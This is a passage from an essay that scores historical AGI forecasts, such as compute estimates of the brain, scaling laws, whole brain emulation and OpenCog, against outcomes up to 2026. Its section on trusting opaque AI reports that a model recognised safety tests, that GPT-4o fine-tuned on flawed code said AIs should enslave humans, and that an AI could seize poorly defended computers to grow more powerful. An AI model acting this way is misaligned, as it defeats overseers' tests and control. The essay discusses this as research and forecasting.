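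By then OpenAI had released GPT-3, and Yudkowsky accepted that its success was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view of AI progress, because Amodei had more or less predicted it. He still didn't believe that simply extending the GPT design to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and training it on 10¹³ samples would produce human-equivalent performance.

Nobody has run exactly the experiment Yudkowsky imagined. If a sample means a token, developers have already exceeded his number of samples, since Kimi K2 trained on 1.55 × 10¹³ tokens. But Kimi K2 has about 10¹² parameters, 300 times fewer than he imagined. The success of current models shows that a much smaller network can do more than he seems to have expected. It doesn't show that text prediction alone would have been enough at his scale, because developers have also added later training on problems with checkable answers.

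In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he used to say stacking more transformer layers wouldn't get all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 was already past the point where he had thought this approach would stop. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. In a TED talk the same year he guessed that AI would surpass humanity after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". In 2011 he had guessed about ten more insights the size of Pearl's work on causality. The two guesses use different units, so they can't be compared directly, but by 2023 he was measuring the distance to AGI in advances in neural networks.

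*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he published with Nate Soares in 2025, goes further and argues that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone. This warning makes sense only if such techniques might be enough to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that modern AIs are grown rather than crafted, meaning that engineers understand the training process but neither decide nor know what ends up inside the network. Yudkowsky thought in 1998 that intelligence could not come about this way, but by 2025 his case for stopping AI development centred on the fact that it could.

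Critics complain that he never properly explained when and why he changed his mind, or which of his arguments about hand-built AI still apply to trained networks. The complaint seems fair. His public statements record the change, and GPT-4 was clearly part of the reason, but they don't explain what he had misunderstood in 2008. He would presumably answer that he was wrong about how soon networks would become powerful but right about why they would be dangerous.

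### Whether anyone can trust an AI that nobody understands

Yudkowsky's objection to neural networks was partly about safety from the start. In the conversation that opens *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he says that even if someone could build an AI without understanding it, they couldn't predict a good outcome, and for all they knew it would "slaughter orphans". He made the same point in his 2008 book chapter, where he wrote that networks are opaque and hard to make less so, and that the people who invented and improved them weren't thinking about the long-term problem of making AI safe. He feared that they would have to redo thirty years of work.

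His November 2008 post complicates this a little. He called a neural network more analysable than a symbolic program because more of the real thinking happens on the chip, where he could look at it. A symbolic program, he wrote, depends on the person who types in the statements. Researchers can see every number in a modern network and record every step of its computation, but they mostly can't say what those numbers mean.

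Researchers have made some progress. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so they train a second network to break the model's internal activity down into a much larger number of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a clear meaning. In 2024 Anthropic extracted about 34 million of them from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in text or in pictures. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, the model began mentioning the bridge in almost everything it said.

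In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how features influence one another while a model works out an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum while another worked out that its last digit was 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked it how it had done this, it described the standard method of carrying the one. So a model's own explanation isn't a reliable guide to what happens inside it. The researchers said their method gave them a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that it could take hours to understand how the model answered a short one.

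As of 2026, nobody can explain most of what the largest networks do, or inspect one and certify that it has no harmful aims, so Yudkowsky's description has held up well. His conclusion that such systems can't be trusted is harder to judge, because people rely on many well-tested things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered how it works in 1971. Language models behave acceptably in the great majority of conversations, which someone who took the remark about orphans literally would not have expected.

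Unlike aspirin in a clinical trial, an AI may be able to detect that it is being tested, which weakens the comparison. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested, which makes its good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. Yudkowsky was also thinking of an AI so powerful that its makers couldn't correct it after a mistake. Good behaviour by weaker systems, which people can retrain or switch off, is limited evidence of how such an AI would behave.

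There are also signs that training can change a model in ways its developers don't foresee. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, and did nothing else to make it malicious. When they then asked it a set of questions unrelated to code, it gave disturbing answers about a fifth of the time, for instance that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers at OpenAI later found features inside the model that seemed to represent a villainous character, and could improve its behavior by turning them down. They could also undo most of the damage by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples. The researchers understood and controlled the model better than Yudkowsky's 2008 remarks would suggest, but only after the unexpected behavior had appeared.

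## Predictions that rested on computing power, including copied brains

Some forecasters tried to predict when AGI would arrive without knowing how anyone would build it. They estimated how much computing a human brain does, looked at how fast computers were getting cheaper, and calculated the year in which a machine would match the brain. This method let them avoid the arguments about insights, knowledge and neural networks, and many AI researchers thought it naive. It has done better than most rival approaches, though partly for reasons the forecasters didn't foresee.

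### From brain size to a date

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, because robot vision programs do a similar job. In his calculation, a retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so a program that did the work of a whole brain should need about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

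Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Garry Kasparov, using special chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, since a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

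To get a date, he plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. That amount had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. At that rate, a $1,000 machine would reach 10¹⁴ in the 2020s.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his estimate of the brain's computing power on its connections instead. He assumed that it has a hundred trillion of them, all working at once, and that each does about 200 calculations a second. The total is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. In Edge's *The Singularity*, from the early 2000s, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about twenty years. In a later timeline, printed in the German computing magazine Computerwoche, he predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2020, that computers would be able to simulate an entire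 brain in 2025, and that machines would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence in 2030.

The two men's estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of 200, but they still predicted the same decade because they expected computing power to grow exponentially. A factor of 200 is fewer than eight doublings, or about eight years at Moravec's fastest rate. Moravec's own estimate also rose considerably. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled putting the brain at 10¹² operations a second in 1974, 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. The 1974 figure had led him to think that an Apollo-scale effort could link a million of Intel's new chips and reach that speed in about ten years. When nobody offered to fund it, he began predicting when an ordinary buyer could afford such a machine.

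These dates were predictions of when the hardware would be powerful enough, not of when it would become intelligent. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines with this much power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, which left a couple of decades to develop the software. He also foresaw roughly how the software would be developed. He had noticed that programmers wrote small robot programs by hand, while programs of tens of megabytes learned most of their content from examples. He expected big computers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in the robot, to process large training sets and distil the results into settings that the maker could copy into every machine. AI companies now work in much the same way.

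But Moravec misjudged how much people would spend. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, and he thought nobody would dedicate a twenty-million-dollar machine to making one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Sam Altman has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Moravec's own point about copying explains why the expense makes sense, since a company can train a model once and then run it for millions of people.

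### Legg's forecast for the 2020s

Since 1999, Shane Legg had been predicting that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. In his 2009 annual review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg plotted fifty years of the world's fastest computers by their scores on LINPACK, a test in which they solve large systems of equations. He expected the trend to reach about 10¹⁸ FLOP a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030.

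Unlike Moravec, Legg didn't need these numbers to match a brain. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Faster computers help with that too, because researchers can search through more candidates, and an algorithm too inefficient for a slow machine may be good enough on a fast one. He expected that within ten years neural networks and related methods would produce models powerful enough to do the job of the brain's cortex in an AGI.

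Legg's forecast, expressed as a probability distribution, peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028, with 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how he could be so confident when people with similar knowledge disagreed, and mentioned Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends gave similar estimates, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. By 2011 he was giving a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, which allowed for a much longer delay.

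At the end of 2011 he also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019 separate networks could do each of these things, but nobody had combined them in one system. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato did most of this with a single network, which captioned pictures, held simple conversations, played video games and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but couldn't hear. The forecast, made before the 2012 ImageNet result, was a near miss.

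The hardware forecasts themselves are easy to score.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Moravec: $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 2020s | About half that in 2025 |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ in 2020 | About 4 × 10¹³ |
| Legg: the fastest supercomputer reaches 10¹⁸ by 2020 | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, 1.1 × 10¹⁸ in 2022 |
| Legg: 10²⁰ before 2030 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ on the same test in 2025 |

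The first two rows use the prices of Nvidia gaming cards and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The last row is unfair to Legg because LINPACK, the benchmark it uses, requires 64-bit arithmetic and AI training doesn't. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which xAI had running in 2024, can do about 10²⁰ operations a second at the 16-bit precision that developers use for training.

The year Legg thought most likely for AGI has passed, and whether he was right depends on what counts as AGI. He had predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did. His own view has barely changed. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he still gives even odds by 2028 for a system that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil also repeated his 1999 prediction that a machine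 would pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people in five-minute text conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, although Kurzweil had a much longer and harder test in mind.

### A human mind on a desktop computer

Yudkowsky made forecasts like Moravec's when he was younger, but by 2008 he thought making them was silly. He reasoned that unless programmers copy the brain's own algorithms, the hardware a mind needs depends on how clever its designers are, so you can learn very little from counting the brain's operations.

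In a comment during the debate, he guessed that a mind about as formidable as a human could be built on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even one from 1996. If a superintelligence designed the mind, a substantially less powerful computer might be enough. He called this a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. He no longer thought evolution had designed the brain very cleverly. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so a one-second thought has to finish in about a hundred steps. He suspected that the brain's parallelism was mostly a way of looking up stored answers to make up for this slowness, and that a processor running at two billion cycles a second could do without most of it.

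The claim was extreme by Moravec's standards. In a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, Moravec compared a 2008 personal computer to a brain weighing about a tenth of a gram. A human brain weighs about 1,500 grams, so Yudkowsky was suggesting that good design could improve on evolution by a factor of about 15,000. For a fast machine of 1996, which ran at about 100 MIPS, the factor would be a million. But Moravec recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and joked that the field just needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

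Hanson took nearly the opposite view. After the 2011 live debate, he wrote that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough for people to run "old methods more vigorously". He expected the abilities of future superintelligences to come mainly from their content and computing resources.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. A good graphics card of 2008 could do about 10¹² FLOP a second. If it had enough memory and never paused, it would need 2 × 10¹³ seconds, or roughly 630,000 years, to do the same amount of computation. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and the systems of 2026 are well ahead of it.

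A fairer comparison might be with a human life, since Yudkowsky was talking about a mind as capable as a person. Thirty years is about a billion seconds. By Moravec's figure, a brain does about 10²³ operations in that time, so training GPT-4 took 200 times as many. By Kurzweil's figure, the two are about equal. Whether GPT-4's training was wasteful by human standards therefore depends on how much computation a brain does, which nobody has established. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP a second was more likely than not to be enough to match a brain, but considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

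By any of these figures, Yudkowsky's desktop would need a far better learning method than any yet found. To train GPT-4 on the 2008 card in thirty years, the method would have to be about 20,000 times as efficient as OpenAI's.

Hanson's remark fits the record much better, but it overstates the role of cheap hardware. The winning ImageNet network of 2012 used two gaming cards for less than a week. By unconfirmed reports, GPT-4 used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for a little over three months. Each A100 was about 200 times as fast at this kind of work as one of the gaming cards, but OpenAI used about 12,500 times as many chips for about 17 times as long. Total computation therefore grew roughly 40-million-fold, with a factor of about 200,000 coming from the use of more chips for longer. Each A100 also cost at least twenty times as much as a gaming card. Cheap gaming hardware got deep learning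 started, and companies then spent enormous sums on it because it kept improving.

### Why running a model is so much cheaper than training it

A language model does about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter to produce one token. Training uses trillions of tokens and takes about three times as many operations for each, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a thousand-token answer. Training it on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about four billion times as much.

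Small language models of the 2020s partly support Yudkowsky's estimate. A model with seven billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so a 2008 graphics card could do the arithmetic for about 70 tokens a second. But even compressed, the parameters take up about 3.5 gigabytes, more than those cards could hold, so the computer would have to read them from its main memory for every token. That would slow it to perhaps three tokens a second, which is slower than most people read but fast enough for a conversation.

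The 1996 machine is far too slow. In 2024 the start-up EXO Labs ran language models on a 1997 Pentium II. A model with 260,000 parameters wrote simple stories quickly, but one with a billion parameters took almost two minutes per token.

Better training has also made small models far more capable. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models that run on a single top gaming card were only about six to twelve months behind the best models of any size. Such a card does about 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same as Moravec's figure for the brain. If models of that size keep improving, Moravec's figure may turn out to be about right. Yudkowsky may also turn out to be right that a personal computer is enough for AGI, though not about which decade's computer would be.

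But Yudkowsky was talking about a mind, and the small team in his story would have to create one before they could run it. A desktop running a trained model relies on a vast computation done elsewhere. The model also learns very little from its own experience, because changing its parameters takes much more computation than running it. Yudkowsky said only that such a design is possible, and failure to find the design can't refute that. Still, his claim was a badly misleading guide to what kind of project would succeed, because it suggested that a team with the right ideas wouldn't need much money for computers.

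### Scaling laws

The old forecasters had no theory of why more computing power should produce more intelligence. Researchers found part of one by measuring it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's errors fall along a smooth curve as the network, the training text and the computation grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, including Chinchilla, and fitted this formula:

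*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*L*, the loss, measures the model's average error in predicting the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because the preceding text doesn't always determine what comes next. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The DeepMind fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The training compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND*.

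Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so *C* is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The limited size of the network adds 0.08 to the loss and the limited amount of text adds 0.16, bringing the loss to about 1.94, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

If ten times the compute is split evenly between a larger network and more text, the network and the text each grow by a factor of about 3.2. The loss falls to about 1.86, which removes a little under a third of the loss that could still be removed. Each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a smaller amount. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the data and got noticeably different constants but the same general shape.

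The constants depend on the network's architecture, the training text and the training procedure. A better architecture can lower *A*, and even a modest reduction is valuable because α is only 0.34. Halving *A* lets a network with about an eighth of the parameters do equally well on that term. An architecture can also change the exponents, and then its advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. Among transformers, Kaplan and colleagues found that details such as the ratio of depth to width made surprisingly little difference.

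Yudkowsky recognized that extra computing power could matter a lot, but he thought of it as something an AI would gain after somebody had already made it work. In his account of a hard takeoff, a stupid algorithm gets very little from a few orders of magnitude more computing power, while a moderately clever one might turn a ten-thousand-fold increase into a tenfold gain. He imagined an AI getting such an increase by taking over poorly defended computers on the Internet. Developers instead found that they needed the extra computing power to make AI work in the first place.

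The formula predicts how well a model will guess the next token, but it doesn't give a date for AGI, because nobody has a second formula that converts this into the ability to run a company or prove a theorem. Legg didn't think scale alone would be enough. In 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that language models lacked episodic memory, which lets people remember a particular thing after hearing it once, and that he expected a change in architecture to solve this.

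### How much came from compute and how much from algorithms

The best-known attempt to separate the effects of larger scale and better algorithms is *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and token could become more effective every year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. Even so, they attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger scale and the rest to algorithms.

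This work is the source of the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues could only partly explain. Counting doublings gives a rough comparison of compute with algorithms. Training compute rose about 40-million-fold between the ImageNet network and GPT-4, or about 25 doublings.

| Estimated gain from algorithms, 2012–2023 | Doublings | Compute's share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|
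| 22,000× (Ho and colleagues) | 14.4 | 64% |
| 3,360× (Gundlach and colleagues, large models) | 11.7 | 68% |
| 76× (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 6.2 | 80% |

The shares are only illustrative, since the ImageNet network classified pictures and GPT-4 is mainly a language model. But compute has the larger share in every row, even though the estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of almost 300.

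Amodei and Byrnes disagree just as widely about how fast progress has been since the transformer, largely because they count different things as progress. It has been fast if one counts every improvement other than buying more chips, but probably much slower if one counts only better ways to learn from the same text.

Dividing the credit is also a problem, because the large gain in the middle row needed both the transformer and the compute. People can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the chips deserve part of the credit. The small-model row is discouraging for Yudkowsky's desktop, which needed about as large a gain as Ho and colleagues found in eleven years of research, but on a small machine, where most of that gain disappears.

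### Chips or papers for 2008

In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky accepted that most of the interesting recent results had come from people spending huge amounts on compute, and said it was reasonable to expect this to continue if AGI came soon. But he attributed this to the researchers' cognitive limitations, not to a basic fact about computer science, and thought a cleverer civilisation would have found a cheaper way.

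Chess gives him some support. Deep Blue needed a special supercomputer to beat Kasparov in 1997. In 2020 Michael Hippke estimated from experiments that Stockfish, a modern chess program, could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer, so the hardware was good enough before anyone knew how to write such a program. But Stockfish became this efficient partly because volunteers' computers played enormous numbers of test games, which took computing power that nobody had in 1994.

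Readers of the debate have tried to settle it by imagining that someone could send researchers in 2008 either a large shipment of modern AI chips, with everything needed to run them, or the paper that introduced the transformer and a few others from the following years. People who favour the papers argue that researchers with only the chips would have needed many years to work out what to do with them, whereas the papers would have let them start at once on the hardware they had and shown them what hardware to build next.

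The fastest supercomputer of 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, did about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At full speed, it could have trained GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters, in about six months. GPT-J writes fluent paragraphs and simple programs, which would have amazed people in 2008. Training GPT-3 on Roadrunner would have taken about ten years, and GPT-4 more than 600.

The papers would probably have brought the first impressive language models forward by a decade, but everything after that would have had to wait for chips. The papers also depended on chips, because the transformer's designers chose its details by trying variants on graphics cards, and the scaling laws came from training hundreds of models. With the chips, researchers in 2008 could have run those experiments. They already had backpropagation and the LSTM, and some of them already believed in large networks, so they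 might have needed less time than the other side assumes.

Yudkowsky's reply may well be true, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Real researchers were going to build AI, so a forecast made in 2008 had to account for their limitations as well as the speed of computers. Through the following decade, the training compute of notable models doubled about every six months, and this was usually what made the new ones better. Someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would have been very surprised by this, while someone who believed Hanson would have been much less so.

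### Copying the brain

Whole brain emulation relies most directly on computing power because it needs no theory of intelligence. Hanson expected it to come first because most older AI researchers thought hand-coded AI was many decades away, while trend projections suggested emulation would take two to six decades.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, set out the standard plan the same year. The first step is to scan a brain. Technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into slices about 50 nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope at a resolution of about five nanometres, fine enough to show the connections between neurons. A scan of a whole human brain at that resolution would contain about 10²¹ voxels, or three-dimensional pixels.

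Software then has to turn the images into a model by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, finding its connections, and inferring each connection's type and strength from its appearance. Neuroscientists must supply equations for how every type of neuron and connection behaves. Finally, a computer runs the model, linked to a simulated or robotic body.

Nobody knew how much biological detail a copied brain would need, and the computing power required depends on that. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirement for different levels of detail, and for each level they gave the earliest year in which they thought a million dollars might buy enough processing power.

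| What the model includes | FLOP a second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, joined by simple connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrical activity along each neuron's branches | 10²² | 2033 |
| The chemistry inside the cells as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 |

Even the least demanding of these needs 10,000 times as much computing power as Moravec estimated. His estimate was for an efficient program that does the same job as a group of neurons, and he said that his allowance of 1,000 instructions a second per neuron was probably too small to simulate one.

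The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, but it cost several hundred million dollars. In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and Japanese universities used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion connections. The team built its model from general data about how mouse neurons connect rather than copying a particular mouse's brain, because nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain in enough detail.

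Scanning is much further behind. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reported in 1999 that Kurzweil expected technology capable of scanning an entire human brain by 2020 to 2025. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published the most detailed map yet of a piece of human brain. It covered one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the whole, and took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need more than a million petabytes. The largest brain mapped completely at this level is a fruit fly's, with about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring diagram into a simple simulation in 2024 and correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and set off feeding, but the model doesn't learn and leaves out most of the chemistry.

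The modelling step may be the hardest. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but forty years later nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated its neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The wiring diagram predicted the responses poorly, partly because neurons also affect each other through chemicals that spread outside the connections, which a scan of the wiring alone would miss.

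Armstrong and Sotala class the roadmap as a plan, meaning a prediction that a certain method will work if someone carries it out. Nobody has carried it out, so the lack of emulations doesn't show that the method is wrong. It does count against Hanson's guess that emulation would come before AI. Yudkowsky expected AI to come first, and in 2026 AI is far ahead. He deserves only modest credit, because both men were very unsure about dates and neither expected the kind of AI that arrived. Hanson's estimate of two to six decades runs from 2028 to 2068, so emulation could still come when he thought it would. But brain-mapping laboratories now rely on neural networks to trace neurons through their images, which makes it hard to see how emulation could have come first.

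## Systems assembled from many specialised modules

Most researchers who called themselves AGI builders in the 2000s wanted to understand the parts of a mind and write a program for each, whereas brain emulation would let people copy the parts without understanding them. They planned designs, usually called cognitive architectures, with separate modules for memory, reasoning, perception, attention and goals, connected so that each could help the others. Anyone who spent years on one was in effect betting that a machine needs many purpose-built parts to have broad ability.

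### Minsky's argument for variety

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, gave the best-known defence of building AI from specialised modules in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), he complained that AI researchers wanted to explain intelligence the way physicists explain matter, from as few assumptions as possible. He thought biology was the better model, because a brain's abilities come from thousands of specialised subsystems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

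Minsky thought a mind needs several ways of storing knowledge, along with managers that switch to another method when one gets stuck. A person who hears "Mary gave Jack the book", for example, forms a rough picture of the scene, a sense of what handing something over feels like, a script for how giving usually goes, and some guesses about what Mary and Jack want. Minsky thought no single way of storing knowledge suits all of these.

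He criticised both camps of his day on these grounds. He thought symbolic programs were too rigid for everyday life, where every rule has exceptions. Neural networks recognised patterns well but couldn't reason or parse sentences. He blamed their uniform structure, which left them without an adequate short-term memory. He thought it was a mistake to ask which approach was best, and wanted systems that combined them.

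The cognitive architectures Soar and ACT-R already existed. Soar solves problems by applying if-then rules to a working memory, and ACT-R models human psychology in enough detail to predict, for example, how long people take to recall a fact. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey chapter by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, reports a common complaint that neither has adequate machinery for large-scale creative thinking. Goertzel, a mathematician who helped popularise the term AGI, thought he could do better. In 2008 he and his colleagues released OpenCog, an open-source project that grew out of his company Novamente.

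### How OpenCog was supposed to think

OpenCog keeps its knowledge in a shared store called the AtomSpace, a large network of nodes and links. A node might stand for a ball, a word or a goal, and a link might record that balls are round. Each node or link carries numbers for how probable it is, how much evidence supports that probability, and how important it currently is. All the modules read from and write to this store, so one module can use another's results.

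| Module | Its job |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) | Draws uncertain conclusions from what the system knows |
| MOSES | Evolves small programs that carry out a skill |
| Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) | Divides processing time among items in the store |
| DeSTIN | Finds patterns in images, using a neural network |
| RelEx | Analyses English sentences with hand-written rules |
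| OpenPsi | Keeps track of urges and goals |

Suppose an OpenCog character in a world of toy blocks wants a ball that is on top of a high wall. The vision system adds the ball, the wall and some loose blocks to the AtomSpace. OpenPsi makes getting the ball the current goal, which raises the ball's importance. ECAN treats importance as a currency that spreads along links, so nearby ideas such as height, climbing and blocks also become more important, while the rest of the AtomSpace gets little attention.

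PLN now reasons backwards from the goal. The character can reach the ball if it stands on something high enough, so PLN has to estimate whether a pile of blocks would be safe to climb. Say it knows that 90% of piles are stable and that 80% of stable things are safe to climb. It also knows that half of all objects are stable and half are safe to climb, which implies that only 20% of unstable things are safe. Its rule for deduction combines these figures:

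*P*(safe | pile) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The rule assumes that a stable pile is as likely to be safe as any other stable thing. This may be wrong, so PLN also attaches a confidence value to the answer.

A pile of blocks looks promising, but the character has no procedure for building one it can climb. MOSES tries many small programs in a simulation, keeps the best, and looks for features they share before producing more. If it finds that every successful program puts each block beside a slightly higher stack, the system can store this pattern as a new concept, which people would call a staircase. PLN can then use the concept the next time something is out of reach.

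Goertzel called this kind of mutual help cognitive synergy. Each method used alone soon has too many possibilities to search. With ten possible actions at each of twelve steps, there are 10¹² plans to consider. If another module can rule out half of the actions at every step, 5¹² plans remain, about 244 million, or 4,096 times fewer. Goertzel expected general intelligence to come from many such savings, with all the modules helping one another at once.

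### The dates on the roadmap

The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Goertzel, who had titled a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", joked at the 2009 Singularity Summit that he had seven years left. He added that the ten-year estimate had assumed people really tried. OpenCog's roadmap for 2009 to 2011 described the work as the early stages of building a human-level AGI that would also surpass people in various ways. A longer roadmap from 2011 set out developmental stages ending in full human-level AGI in 2019–2021, followed by recursive self-improvement in 2021–2023.

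None of that happened. The developers made quick progress at first, producing chatbots, characters for virtual worlds, some work with robots and tools for reasoning about biomedical data. But DeSTIN got about as far as recognising handwritten digits, MOSES remained limited to small problems, and the AtomSpace was hard to spread across many computers. Goertzel and Yu's *From here to AGI* described the field's complex architectures as partially implemented and inadequately tested, which also fairly describes OpenCog.

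Goertzel later blamed a lack of money, saying that the milestones had always depended on funding and that the computing time for GPT-3 alone had cost much more than had ever been spent on OpenCog. He also admitted that weaknesses in the old software would have kept the team from reaching human-level AGI without very awkward workarounds, although he thought better funding would have let them fix those weaknesses much sooner.

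The comparison with GPT-3 is accurate, but it leaves out why OpenAI could raise the money. Neural networks gave useful results while they were small and got predictably better as they grew, so each success helped fund the next one. OpenCog had nothing like the ImageNet result of 2012 to show investors. Goertzel also explained this, arguing that synergy appears only when all the parts are in place, so a half-finished system may look unimpressive even if the design is right. That could be true, but it also means years of weak results could never count against the design.

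The successor to OpenCog is Hyperon, which Goertzel's team began building around 2020. It has a new programming language and a new AtomSpace that works better across many machines and with neural networks. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) reports his estimate that Hyperon could "fairly likely" reach human-level AGI in five to seven years with reasonable funding. He also thought OpenAI and DeepMind were putting their resources into intellectual dead ends. In a 2023 talk, which the Stiles-Nicholson Brain Institute in Florida lists as "AGI is 5 Years Away!", he argued that language models fall short of real autonomy.

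The team released an early test version of Hyperon in 2024. The window he gave in 2020, from 2025 to 2027, is still open, but as of late 2026 Hyperon has no public result that comes close to the range of the leading language models. Its designers now expect to use such models as components. If a Hyperon system becomes an AGI, people will argue about how much of its ability came from the architecture rather than the language model inside it.

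### Yudkowsky, Wang and Hawkins

Yudkowsky also proposed a modular design, in "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". He wrote it in about 2002, so it isn't covered by his rule that readers should excuse his work from 2001 or earlier. Like Minsky, he thought AI researchers had gone wrong by looking for a single essence of intelligence, when human intelligence is a system of many interdependent parts that evolution shaped separately.

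Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" divided a mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A modality is a system for handling one kind of information, such as vision, and has built-in ways of noticing regularities in that information. Concepts are patterns abstracted from experience in the modalities, thoughts are structures made of concepts, and deliberation is a sequence of thoughts directed at a problem. Yudkowsky expected that programmers would have to build all five levels before general intelligence appeared.

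In a 2002 paper, Yudkowsky thought a seed AI should have a modality for program code, because human programmers have no sense organ for code and work like blind painters. Nobody built the design. Language models became very good at programming without a special sense for code, which they receive as tokens, just as they receive poetry or recipes. His prediction on this question therefore fared worse than his later arguments against Hanson would suggest.

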